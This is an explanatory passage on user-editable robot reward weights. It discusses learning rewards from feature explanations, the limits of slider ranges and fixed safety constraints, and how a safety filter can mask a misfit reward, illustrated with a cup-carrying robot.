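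In theory, this could work quickly. If the explanations were random, each comparison would halve the range of possible rewards on average, so five comparisons would leave about 3 per cent of it. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may not be random.

The method was tested in five simulated settings, with no human participants reported. In the dog-walking task, the car's average score was −4.19 when it learned from ranked runs alone and −2.01 when it also learned from explanations that showed whether each feature counted for or against. The best possible score was −2.00. When the explanations showed how much each feature mattered but not in which direction, the score fell to −15.6. A tester could confirm that dogs were important without the car learning to stop for them. This is a strong reason for an editing tool to show "avoids the laptop" or "seeks the laptop" instead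 of a bar labelled "laptop: important".

The method is also demanding for testers. When the reward is a weighted sum, the most informative of these explanations is the list of weights, and a user who could reliably accept or reject that list could already spot a faulty objective by reading it. Testers may do better choosing between two explanations, since comparing is usually easier than judging one alone, but experiments with people would have to confirm this.

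### Limits on what users can change

Because every check can fail, a designer may also want to restrict the edits. The simplest restriction is a range for each slider. If the laptop weight must stay between 1.5 and 6, moving its slider can't make the robot take path A or path C on the original table.

The range gives less protection than it appears to, because the robot's path depends on the ratio between weights. If a user leaves the laptop weight at 6 but halves the length weight from 1 to 0.5, the robot takes path C, just as it would with a laptop weight of 12 and a length weight of 1. Limiting the ratio would prevent this but would not guarantee good behaviour in other scenes. For example, at a permitted laptop weight of 2, the robot takes the direct path past the moved laptop.

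The range also blocks reasonable requests. Someone with irreplaceable work on the laptop may want path C and accept the delay. Someone whose old laptop no longer works may want path A because it is fastest. A range based on typical users would wrongly reject both requests as mistakes.

A safety constraint that the user can't change is a firmer limit. The robot discards any path that breaks the constraint before it compares the scores of the rest, so no combination of weights can bring that path back. Such constraints suit serious dangers, but the designer has to constrain the right quantity. For example, a rule that keeps the arm 30 centimetres from people would stop a care robot from feeding somebody, while a limit on force would allow feeding and still prevent the robot from pressing hard enough to hurt. People who need unusual help are the most likely to want something that a general rule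 forbids.

Safety constraints can also hide a bad edit. *Asking Smarter Questions* warns that a robot with a safety filter shows people only acceptable behaviour, and that rewards fitted to their judgements of that behaviour score too highly the behaviour they would reject. Participants in the study were shown simulated runs instead.

The cup-carrying robot could have the same problem. Suppose a rule forbids any path with a closeness above 3, and the robot has learned a laptop weight of 0.5 when the user wants 2. On the original table, the rule excludes path A, so the robot takes path B and the weight looks right. In another scene, the rule allows both available paths, one with length 10 and closeness 3 and the other with length 13 and closeness 1. At the learned weight, length plus weighted closeness totals 11.5 for the first path and 13.5 for the second, so the robot takes the first and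 goes close to the laptop. At the user's weight, the totals are 16 and 15, so the robot would take the second. A preview could expose this error by showing, in simulation, which path the robot would have chosen on the original table without the rule.

Limits could also depend on who bears the risk. An owner who wants the cup to pass close to their own laptop could get a warning, a preview and the option to go ahead. Edits that bring hot coffee closer to a visitor should have a firm limit, because the visitor hasn't agreed to the risk. Researchers could test such limits by asking people which edits they want before telling them which are allowed, then counting how many reasonable requests each limit would block.
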